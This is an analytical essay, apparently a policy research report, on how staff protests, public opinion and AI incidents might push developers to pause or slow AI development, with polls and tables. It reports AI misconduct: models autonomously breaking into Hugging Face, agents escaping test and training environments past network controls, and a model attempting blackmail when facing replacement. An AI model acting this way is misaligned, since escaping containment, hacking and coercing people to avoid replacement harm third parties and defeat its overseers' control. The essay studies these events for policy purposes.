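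The companies announced no new concessions in their replies. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own detriment, and that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security. By 5 December only 11 days had passed, less time than Google took to respond to the Maven letter, so it was too early to say that the staff had failed.

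One option under discussion was to keep the most capable models for internal use. Users could not boycott a model they had never seen, and outsiders might not know it existed. Employees would then be almost the only people able to raise an alarm in time.

### What separated successes from failures

The table compares the main cases. Lags run from the date of the letter or, for the super PAC, from the May meeting.

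| Case | Staff involved | Threat to leave | Demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Over 4,000, about 6% | Some resigned | Drop one contract | Google decided not to renew, after 58 days |
| OpenAI board, 2023 | 747, or 97% | Nearly all, with jobs waiting | Bring back Altman and replace the board | Mostly granted in under 2 days |
| Project Nimbus, 2024 | About 50 dismissed | None organized | Drop a contract worth $1.2 billion | Refused |
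| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | Nearly 900 at two companies | At least one senior departure | Refuse the Pentagon's terms | OpenAI changed some wording within days; Google accepted the terms about two months later |
| Google's Pentagon contract, April 2026 | About 1,000, or 0.5% | None organized | Refuse classified work | Refused |
| Super PAC, May 2026 | Unknown | None reported | Clarify OpenAI's links | Public statement within weeks |

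Google gave up Maven when only about 6% of its employees had signed the letter. The signatories included senior engineers who would have been hard to replace and whom other companies were eager to hire. In the formula above, a high chance of leaving can make up for a small number of signatures.

The threat to leave was most believable at OpenAI, because Microsoft had offered the employees jobs, which removed most of the personal risk. Few employees will have such an offer. A researcher who objects to AI development in general also has fewer places to move to than one who objects to a particular manager, because most competitors are doing the same work.

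How much a company would lose by agreeing to the demand also fits the pattern. Maven was a small contract, and OpenAI gave up almost nothing by posting about the super PAC. Refusing the Pentagon in 2026 could have brought government retaliation as well as lost sales. Bringing back Altman was a large change, but it protected the company's value.

Six well-known cases are too few to show which factor matters most, and disputes that lead to public letters are probably unrepresentative. Managers may drop a plan after a few researchers object in a meeting, without outsiders ever hearing of it. Staff could therefore have more influence than the failures suggest, especially over technical decisions they carry out themselves. But stopping the training of new models, as some employees wanted in November 2026, would cost a company far more than any successful demand in the table.

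## Whether an AI warning shot would mobilize the public

Some people who want stricter control of AI expect a disaster to persuade others to support it. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, report that some AI security experts thought only a "Three Mile Island for AI" would create enough public pressure to make policymakers act.

A warning shot is an AI incident short of catastrophe that shows the danger clearly enough for people to act on it. It could be an accident, in which an AI system does harm nobody intended, or misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to hurt others. It could also hurt nobody, as when researchers catch a model acting against its developers' wishes in a laboratory test.

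People would probably demand different things after an accident, criminal misuse, or a laboratory test. Victims of an accident can blame a company. After misuse, many people would blame the criminal and want the tool kept out of criminals' hands. A laboratory test may be the best evidence of whether developers can control their models, but it produces no victims for the news to show.

### Five conditions for success

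For a warning shot to reduce the danger, five things have to happen:

1. The incident comes before a catastrophe, while people can still change course.
2. The public hears about it.
3. People attribute it to AI.
4. They see it as a sign of worse to come.
5. The response fits the danger.

The last condition is easy to overlook. For example, a law against AI-generated sexual images may be worthwhile, but it does nothing about a model that its developers cannot control.

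Suppose each step has a 70% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all five is then

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17.

The 70% is illustrative, since nobody has measured these probabilities. At 90% per step the result would be 0.59, and at 50% it would be 0.03, so moderate disagreements about each step can lead to very different estimates of the outcome.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. If 70% were the chance of each step on its own, the chance of all five could be anywhere from 0 to 70%, depending on how often the steps happen together. An incident that stopped trains across a country might be impossible to ignore and easy to trace. If that raised the chance of each of the last three steps to 90%, the chance of all five would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.9³, or about 36%. An incident can also make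 one step more likely and another less likely. Everyone would notice a deadly pandemic, but investigators might never establish that someone had used AI to design the virus.

There could also be several incidents. Once an incident has happened in time, only four steps remain, so its chance of success is 0.7⁴, or 24%. The chance that at least one of three incidents succeeds depends on how they are related:

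| Assumption | Chance that at least one of three succeeds |
|---|---|
| Each has an independent 24% chance | 56% |
| There is an even chance that none can succeed; otherwise each has a 48% chance | 43% |
| Each failure halves the next incident's chance | 37% |
| Each failure raises the next incident's chance by half | 78% |

The last two rows reflect a disagreement over whether people will get used to AI incidents or the evidence will build up until they can no longer dismiss it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor quoted by Kahn and Forlini, takes the second view. He doubted that one hack alone would lead to regulation, but thought American regulators had now had several "wake-up moments".

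### The case that a disaster would curtail AI research

Covid-19 killed millions of people, yet governments did surprisingly little to prepare for the next pandemic. Pessimists conclude that an AI disaster would also change little. The pseudonymous writer lc (2022) replied in *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* that nuclear power is a better comparison. People generally see a pandemic as a natural event, whereas Three Mile Island gave them an industry to blame. In lc's account, regulation then made new American plants too expensive to build, even though no deaths were conclusively linked to the accident.

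lc expected AI research to nearly shut down if the media could blame a large technology company's AI for millions of deaths. Even an unwise response could slow research down. lc compared it to the American response to the attacks of September 2001, which included a war in the wrong country but also much larger security agencies.

Having someone to blame probably matters, but Three Mile Island is a weaker precedent than lc suggests. American utilities had begun cancelling reactor orders before the accident, and regulators licensed more than forty reactors in the decade after it. One commenter on lc's post pointed out that nuclear weapons had largely escaped the restrictions on civilian nuclear power. Governments might likewise restrict commercial AI after a disaster while continuing their own military projects. Strict rules in one country could also let less careful developers elsewhere take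 the lead.

An informal online forecast shows how strong a reaction optimists expect. It assumed a sudden, graphic catastrophe that was unmistakably caused by AI and killed at least a million people in or near a rich country. It gave a more than 75% chance that nearly all seriously dangerous AI work would then stop for at least a month, and a more than 50% chance that it would stop for at least a year.

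However, lc doubted that such a disaster would happen, because an AI capable of killing millions could probably kill everyone. Another commenter expected a large disaster to lead to strong regulation, but thought small ones were more likely and would not have that effect. The argument is therefore most convincing for large disasters, which may never happen.

### Whether people would recognize a warning shot

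Some campaigners argue that a disaster helps only campaigns that have already prepared the public to understand it. For example, an AI system running intensive care equipment might let several thousand patients die because it calculated that this would reduce costs and suffering. The first reports would come from individual hospitals, which might blame a power cut or a faulty software update. By the time investigators found the real cause, many people would have settled on another explanation or lost interest. People who already knew that AI could behave this way would suspect the system sooner and could explain its behavior to others.

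This argument is plausible but hard to test, because campaigners can always explain a failure by saying they had not prepared people enough. The release of ChatGPT is a partial counterexample, since American concern about AI rose sharply afterwards although few people had expected such a system. But very few Americans joined a protest, so preparation may matter more for mobilization than for opinion.

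A more sceptical analysis checks particular kinds of incident against conditions similar to the five above. An AI-designed pandemic would be horrifying, but scientists still dispute the origin of Covid-19, and finding out whether AI had helped create a virus would be even harder. AI would probably also help develop the vaccine, so many people might want more AI.

Cyberattacks are often easier to link to AI, but companies would respond with AI defences. Public attention would depend more on how much an attack disrupted daily life than on how sophisticated it was. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. The company shut its pipeline as a precaution, and drivers queued for petrol. A more advanced attack in 2015 cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians but made little lasting impression outside the security field.

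Armed robots would frighten people, but armies and police forces have introduced them gradually, without a single event that shocked the world. Soldiers' families may also welcome machines that take their relatives' place in combat.

The analysis gives good reasons not to rely on any one of these events. But it covers each kind of incident separately, so it cannot show what effect a series of them would have.

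### The case that people would explain incidents away

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to ban the development of superintelligent AI, expect little from warning shots. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI capable of defeating humanity would not make a clumsy attempt first, so any warning would have to come from a much weaker system. Developers could then say that the weak system failed because it was not intelligent enough and that the solution was to build a better one. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies could say they urgently needed to build AI that could defend against pandemics.

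Yudkowsky and Soares also expect people to get used to such incidents. They call this the "Lemoine effect", after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who said in 2022 that one of the company's chatbots was conscious. The first time an AI tries to escape human control, it may fail so badly that nobody worries. A slightly better attempt then seems familiar, so people ignore that too.

Public alarm might not lead to the right response. After a plane crash, investigators can usually find out what failed and help airlines prevent a repeat. According to If Anyone Builds It, AI developers cannot do the same because they don't understand in detail how their models work, so they can only retrain a model until the bad behaviour becomes rare.

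Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a minor AI disaster could prompt a useful reaction. They point out that the United States responded to the 2001 attacks partly by overthrowing the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to overthrow it. Politicians who already wanted to ban superintelligence could use a minor AI disaster in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares agree on this point with the campaigners who stress preparation.

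Some evidence suggests that even large disasters might not convince sceptics. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, and colleagues brought together people who disagreed about AI risk. The sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%. They said they would raise it only to 0.25% if AI incidents killed 100,000 people or caused more than $10 billion in damage. They would raise it to 1% if shown proof that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down.

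Another possible explanation for the small change after a deadly disaster is that the sceptics expected governments to respond so strongly that the remaining risk would be low. They were also unusually well informed about AI, so their answers are a poor guide to how the public would react.

### Whether leaders would act without a disaster

Others reply that the debate relies on the wrong precedents. Politicians could usually wait for a disaster before regulating an industry because their own lives were not at stake. Uncontrolled AI could kill them too, so once they understand the danger they may treat it like a possible war. Governments recognized the destructive power of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one.

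The nuclear comparison is awkward in one respect, because governments that recognized the power of nuclear weapons raced to build them. Leaders who come to see AI as powerful may likewise conclude they need it first.

Events in 2026 partly support the idea that leaders will act early. In April, Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities worried American security officials and financial regulators. According to Kahn and Forlini, President Trump issued an executive order on AI-powered cyberattacks in early June, although his administration took office wanting to dismantle AI regulation. Later that week, the government temporarily imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, a version with more safeguards, after Amazon found a weakness in Fable. Anthropic had to switch off both models for about two weeks.

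These steps came without mass protest or a major disaster. But officials were worried about attacks on banks and government networks, and the June order ruled out mandatory licensing. In September, Trump was still calling the fear that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". Leaders acted early against a familiar danger, which is weaker evidence that they would act early against an unfamiliar one.

### A laboratory test and an image scandal

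In May 2025 Anthropic reported that one of its models had attempted blackmail in a fictional test scenario when it faced replacement. The report received wide coverage, and it was clear that an AI was responsible. Pew Research Center began interviewing Americans 18 days later and found almost the same level of concern about AI as it had ten months earlier.

A general question about daily life could easily miss a reaction to one test, and there is no good measure of how many people heard about it. *If Anyone Builds It* cites similar cases as warnings that people dismissed, and suggests they did so partly because the cases happened in contrived settings, where the model might only have been playing a role.

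An image scandal several months later provoked a much angrier reaction. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to create sexual images of real women and children. In Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) of Americans that May, outrage and disgust were the most common response, at 34%. Only 13% said they had not heard of the incident.

Many of the respondents blamed Musk personally. One woman quoted in Slingshot Strategies' *FOCUS POLL* wanted Musk and the whole company jailed. This supports lc's view that people react strongly when they have a company to blame. But the poll described the scandal before asking for a reaction, and the anger may not have lasted beyond the interview.

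The scandal also only partly met the fifth condition. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January, and the social network X restricted the feature. Those responses suited the harm, but they had little to do with whether developers could control more powerful models. People had no particular reason to see the images as a sign of worse to come.

### The Hugging Face hack

Platformer called the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's models the first publicly known case of AI agents planning and carrying out such an attack on their own.

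Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July and suspected an AI agent acting on its own, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible, and the story made headlines around the world. Three days later, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had still not explained how the models had worked together or whether its internal controls had failed.

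Nobody seriously disputed that AI had carried out the attack, but people disagreed about what this meant. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety-testing company Apollo Research, called it clear evidence that society did not yet know how to build such agents safely. A critic quoted by The National (2026) complained that talk of "rogue" models distracted from what OpenAI itself had done. SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reported that others suspected a publicity stunt, since the story also advertised how capable the models were.

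Blaming OpenAI could help or hinder a wider response. Anger at a company can build support for regulation, as lc argued. But if people think the cause was one company's carelessness, they may ask only for better security at that company. The suspicion that such incidents are marketing is harder to overcome, because much of the information about them comes from developers. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

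The best evidence of the immediate public reaction comes from an Economist/YouGov poll of 1,559 Americans on 25–27 July, reported by YouGov (2026). It was four to six days after OpenAI's disclosure. The table compares it with the Economist/YouGov poll from May:

| Interviews in 2026 | AI advancing too quickly | About right | Too slowly | "Too quickly" among those who chose an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
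| 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% | 71% |
| 25–27 July | 63% | 24% | 2% | 71% |

The July poll seems to have included a "not sure" option, which would explain its lower first figure. The results had not changed among people who gave an opinion.

Trust in AI's judgement hardly moved either. In a poll that ended on 1 June, about three-quarters of Americans called AI incapable of making ethical decisions (Weimer, 2026, *Americans See AI’s Promise. They Just Don’t Trust It*). In July, 73% did not trust it to make them. The questions may have differed slightly, and most people already held these views, which left little room for a rise. But a shift of 10 points would probably have shown.

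Questions like these may miss some reactions. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that confidence in AI to act in the public interest was 46% in August, almost the same as in late 2024. Over the same period, the share of Americans who felt angry about AI rose from 19% to 30%. Anger may be a better sign of willingness to protest than low confidence. Still, the two surveys were well over a year apart, so the increase could have come long before the hack.

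Those closest to the industry reacted more visibly. Employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier" a week after OpenAI's disclosure, and Representative Greg Casar quickly called for mandatory safety testing and international cooperation. Sign-ups to PauseAI UK's campaign surged only in September, when researchers and company leaders were also issuing warnings, so the hack was only one possible cause.

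Other responses were much as Yudkowsky and Soares had predicted. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said defenders needed AI models without restrictions, because models with safeguards often refuse legitimate security work. His company had used a Chinese model to deal with the attack. Delangue also wanted $100 million of computing power for cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). These may be sensible ways to stop the next attack, but they would also give more people access to more capable AI.

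Campaigners soon tested how to use the incident. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in late July and August, in which liberal and conservative men and women gave moment-by-moment reactions to messages about AI. The message that worked with all of them began with present problems such as lost jobs and harm to children, then used the hack as an example of an emerging problem, and then turned to possible catastrophes.

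This fits the argument that people need some preparation before an incident means much to them. But focus groups are small, and the published summary does not compare the message with one that left out the hack, so the participants might have found the message just as convincing without it.

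## What public pressure could change at AI developers within weeks

OpenAI changed its Pentagon contract three days after announcing it, while President Biden's executive order on AI came eleven months after ChatGPT's release. Such delays matter more the further AI advances in the meantime. One measure of that progress is a model's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in 50% of attempts. METR, the research organization that developed the measure, reported in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

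A response that takes T months therefore spans T/3.6 doublings, during which the time horizon grows by a factor of 2^(T/3.6). The table applies the 2026 rate to lags from earlier cases, to show what the same delays would mean now:

| Response | Lag | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's new contract wording | 3 days | 0.03 | 2% |
| Google's decision to drop Project Maven | 58 days | 0.5 | 44% |
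| Germany's nuclear phase-out law | 111 days | 1.0 | twofold |
| Biden's executive order on AI | 11 months | 3.1 | about eightfold |
| EU AI Act in force, after ChatGPT | 20 months | 5.6 | about 47-fold |

Suppose the best model can complete tasks that take a skilled person 10 hours. Three days later, that task length would have barely increased. It would be about 14 hours after 58 days and about 83 hours, or two working weeks, after eleven months.

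### What the measure leaves out

A model with a 10-hour time horizon fails half of its 10-hour tasks, so anyone who needs it to succeed nearly every time can rely on it only for much shorter tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that the tasks are mostly software engineering. AI may improve at a different rate in biology or persuasion.

An eightfold increase in task length does not make a model eight times as capable, let alone eight times as dangerous. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that test scores can rank models but cannot show how far apart they are. A small rise in a score could reflect a huge gain in ability or almost none. The time horizon also does not measure how well a company contains its models, which mattered a great deal in the Hugging Face hack.

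The calculation is therefore only rough, and a fast takeoff would shorten the doubling time. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict many years of progress within months once AI automates AI research. If progress became ten times faster, as in the scenario from Chan and colleagues, the doubling time would fall from 3.6 months to about 11 days. The time horizon would grow by about 21% in three days and almost 40-fold in 58 days, the time Google took to respond over Maven. The 40-fold figure extrapolates far beyond anything researchers have observed, but it shows how little a two-month response might achieve. People would still need about as long to hear the news and agree on what to demand.

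### What outsiders can see and reverse

Outsiders find out about some of a developer's decisions within hours and about others only if somebody tells them. The table runs roughly from the most visible decisions to the least:

| Decision | How outsiders find out | What reversing it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Product features | Users notice when they open the app | Restoring a setting or an older model |
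| Contract terms | The company publishes them, often only in part | The customer's agreement |
| Public release | The company announces or launches the model | Little before launch; afterwards customers may depend on the model or have downloaded it |
| Internal use | The company or an employee discloses it | An order from managers |
| Training | The company or an employee discloses it | An order from managers, though researchers keep what they have learned |

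Stopping internal use or training is technically easy. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of being told to. But people cannot react to a model they have never heard of, so the public's response lag starts only when the news gets out.

The public can take weeks to learn about a problem at an AI developer. OpenAI once suspended employees' use of an unreleased model and then restored limited access. IT Brief New Zealand, a technology news site, reports that this happened several weeks before OpenAI published its account. If a company kept a dangerous model quiet for four weeks and users then forced a change in three days, the total delay would be 31 days. During that delay, the time horizon would grow by about 22% at the current rate, or about sevenfold in the tenfold scenario.

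Even the victims of an incident may not notice it. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and disclosed three cases in which its models had escaped their test environments. The Beijing newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that two affected companies did not know about the intrusions until Anthropic told them.

Outside researchers can sometimes discover incidents without the developer's help. In the week of 21 September, the research firm Transluce said an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not answered questions about this, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). But outsiders rely on traces that an agent may leave on the internet, so they cannot detect what a model does if it stays inside a company's systems.

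### OpenAI's two pauses

The events of 2026 offer the best test so far of what makes a developer stop:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 July | OpenAI discovers its agents attacking Hugging Face and moves to shut them down |
| Late July | OpenAI begins a two-week pause in some training |
| 7 August | OpenAI decides that its upcoming model Astra may have critical hacking abilities |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces the two-week pause |
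| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower development; the heads of three rivals agree |
| 18 September | Subscribers sue the four companies |
| 20 September | An OpenAI agent gets onto the internet during training; OpenAI stops the run |
| 25 September | OpenAI discloses the escape and a wider pause |
| 28 September | OpenAI delays the release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | The second pause ends |
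| 16 November | OpenAI announces its first assessments by outsiders working inside the company |

The pause announced in August covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models OpenAI intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company also kept its largest planned run on hold. It gives two reasons, the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied it was simply reacting to the hack. A company has an obvious reason to present its caution as foresight, but the measures took substantial resources. OpenAI estimated that, where monitoring applied, it added about 20% to the computing used to run models.

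Public opinion is unlikely to have caused this first pause, because the Economist/YouGov poll of 25–27 July found no change in Americans' views of AI's pace. Staff pressure is harder to rule out. OpenAI restricted some research immediately after the hack, about a week before AI employees published "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July. OpenAI says only that the training pause began in late July, so outsiders cannot tell whether the pause came before or after the statement. Some of the same researchers may have pressed for both the pause and the statement.

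The September pause has a clearer trigger. An agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network controls and sent queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to 北京商报. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as explaining that its safety case, the argument for why the training was safe, had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI stopped that run and later extended the pause to all other training and evaluation of its most capable models.

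Public demands after the escape cannot have caused this pause, because OpenAI disclosed both together on 25 September. Earlier public alarm could still have made managers more cautious. Altman had publicly endorsed a slowdown eight days before the escape, and continuing as normal would have looked bad if the incident had leaked. OpenAI's own evidence is enough to explain why it stopped the affected run, but not to show whether it would have stopped the others if the public had been less alarmed.

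Three days after that disclosure, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had concerns. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that the company needed to balance this against the danger of unauthorized behaviour. Staff concerns and evidence about the model can hardly be separated as causes here, since evaluating models is part of the researchers' job and they did not need a petition to be heard.

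The announcement also came a day before AI executives met President Trump at the White House. The meeting may have affected the timing, but there is no public evidence that officials asked for the delay. By 18 November OpenAI had published risk ratings for a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the delay did not hold up OpenAI's releases for long.

### Nine hours in September

Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development at 10 a.m. Washington time on Saturday 12 September. Elon Musk agreed an hour later, Altman at 12:30 p.m. and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at 7 p.m., according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

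Public pressure is a more plausible cause here than it was for the pauses. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* notes that the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic in protest only days earlier. Members of Congress wanted to act before the midterm elections. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first may have been the companies' only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms someone else would set. Leaders can respond to pressure they expect, so public pressure could have been a cause even though September's polls showed no clear shift.

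But the leaders had not changed their minds in a week, so the public alarm probably affected when they spoke more than what they believed. In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei had compared political institutions to Treebeard, a character in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello, and he had signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that Altman had discussed a joint voluntary pause with OpenAI's staff by 11 September.

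The leaders may also have had commercial reasons to call for a slowdown. OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, which would make a slowdown less costly. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to concentrate power in Anthropic. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. This doesn't prove that the leaders were insincere, since a slowdown could be prudent and also benefit their companies financially.

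Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued, arguing that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make their subscriptions less valuable. They asked a federal court in California to let them represent subscribers nationwide. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the complaint cites the July staff statement as evidence that the coordination had begun earlier.

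September's polls found most Americans in favour of slower development, so the suit does not reflect general opinion, but it affects what campaigners can usefully demand. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down individually and, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), do not object to companies asking the government for rules. If the court accepted their argument, a campaign that persuaded one developer to stop would create no antitrust problem, but a private agreement among several could. OpenAI's second pause, which began two days after the suit, was a decision by one company.

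In November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed a law that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. At the current rate, the time horizon would grow by 46% to 77% during that wait. The wait would be long enough for a campaign as slow as the one against Maven, if people knew about the model, but too short to pass most new laws.

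The public record does not show what prompted this second essay. Anthropic had already asked in September for a national testing law that could block unsafe models, so the essay's proposals developed an existing position. The essay came out in the same month as the midterms and reports that staff feared unreleased models, and either could have influenced the timing. Unlike a pause, the proposals would not change anything at any company until Congress acted.

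### Whether rivals would stop too

A pause at one company may only let the others catch up. When OpenAI paused training in the summer, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Amodei warned in his September essay that if American companies slowed down by more than their lead over Chinese projects, those projects would pull ahead.

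At the current rate of progress, though, a company loses little ground by pausing briefly. A rival that kept working during OpenAI's 11-day pause would have increased its time horizon by about 7%. In a takeoff ten times as fast, the rival's time horizon would have doubled in those 11 days. Companies would therefore find it much easier to agree to a short pause before a takeoff than during one, and campaigners who waited for the danger to become obvious would be asking them to give up far more ground.

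Companies copy one another, at least in what they promise. On 12 September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Altman made a similar promise that day. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic also paused non-essential training and moved about 150 engineers to safety and reliability work in response to its own escapes. These steps may therefore show that similar incidents lead to similar precautions, not that one company followed another.

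In December OpenAI proposed that developers adopt shared rules and show that their safeguards work before passing agreed limits. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, notes that the proposal did not specify the exact threshold. Shared rules could reduce developers' fear of falling behind competitors, but agreeing on them would take longer than one chief executive's decision to stop.

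### Whether a concession would be real

A company can announce a concession that barely affects its business. Both of OpenAI's pauses ended within about two weeks, and the second did not affect ChatGPT or the company's public service for software developers. But OpenAI also made lasting changes to how it trains models. By November it was training them without live internet access and using teams of its own models to look for ways out. Outsiders mostly have to rely on the company's own account of these changes.

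The promise about outside evaluators is easier to check. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire 65 days after Altman's promise. The company kept its word, but the time horizon grows by about half in 65 days at the current rate. OpenAI also set the protocols, including those for publishing findings, so the evaluators' independence will depend partly on how the company handles results it dislikes.

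A court order would be harder to abandon. By 18 November, California had sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which agents had escaped their test environments, and had asked a court to require safeguards. That was about four months, or slightly more than one doubling, after the Hugging Face hack, and any order would take longer still.

Companies may also try to wait until people lose interest. In earlier cases, public attention took roughly seven to ten weeks to halve. In a takeoff ten times as fast, seven weeks would span more than four doublings, so a company could promise a review and finish training the model before the review was due, while the public was still angry.

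### Demands that could work in days

A group that already has members and a specific demand can avoid much of this delay and act while a new movement is still recruiting. The lawyers behind the antitrust suit needed only six days and four named subscribers, because the courts and the law they relied on already existed. The QuitGPT campaign had also begun before OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal.

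The demand also has to be one that a company can meet quickly and outsiders can check. No single developer can "stop the AI race", but it could much more easily respond to a request to publish the safety case for a particular training run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, says developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any training run of this kind on their most advanced models. It calls full safety cases an aspiration, so the company may not have a finished one to publish. Campaigners could still ask for whatever documentation exists, and reporters and lawmakers would easily understand a refusal.

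Campaigners would first have to learn about the run, most likely from an employee. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI now lets staff nominate safety incidents for public disclosure, and its own Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. This could make some incidents public sooner, but the company still controls the timing.
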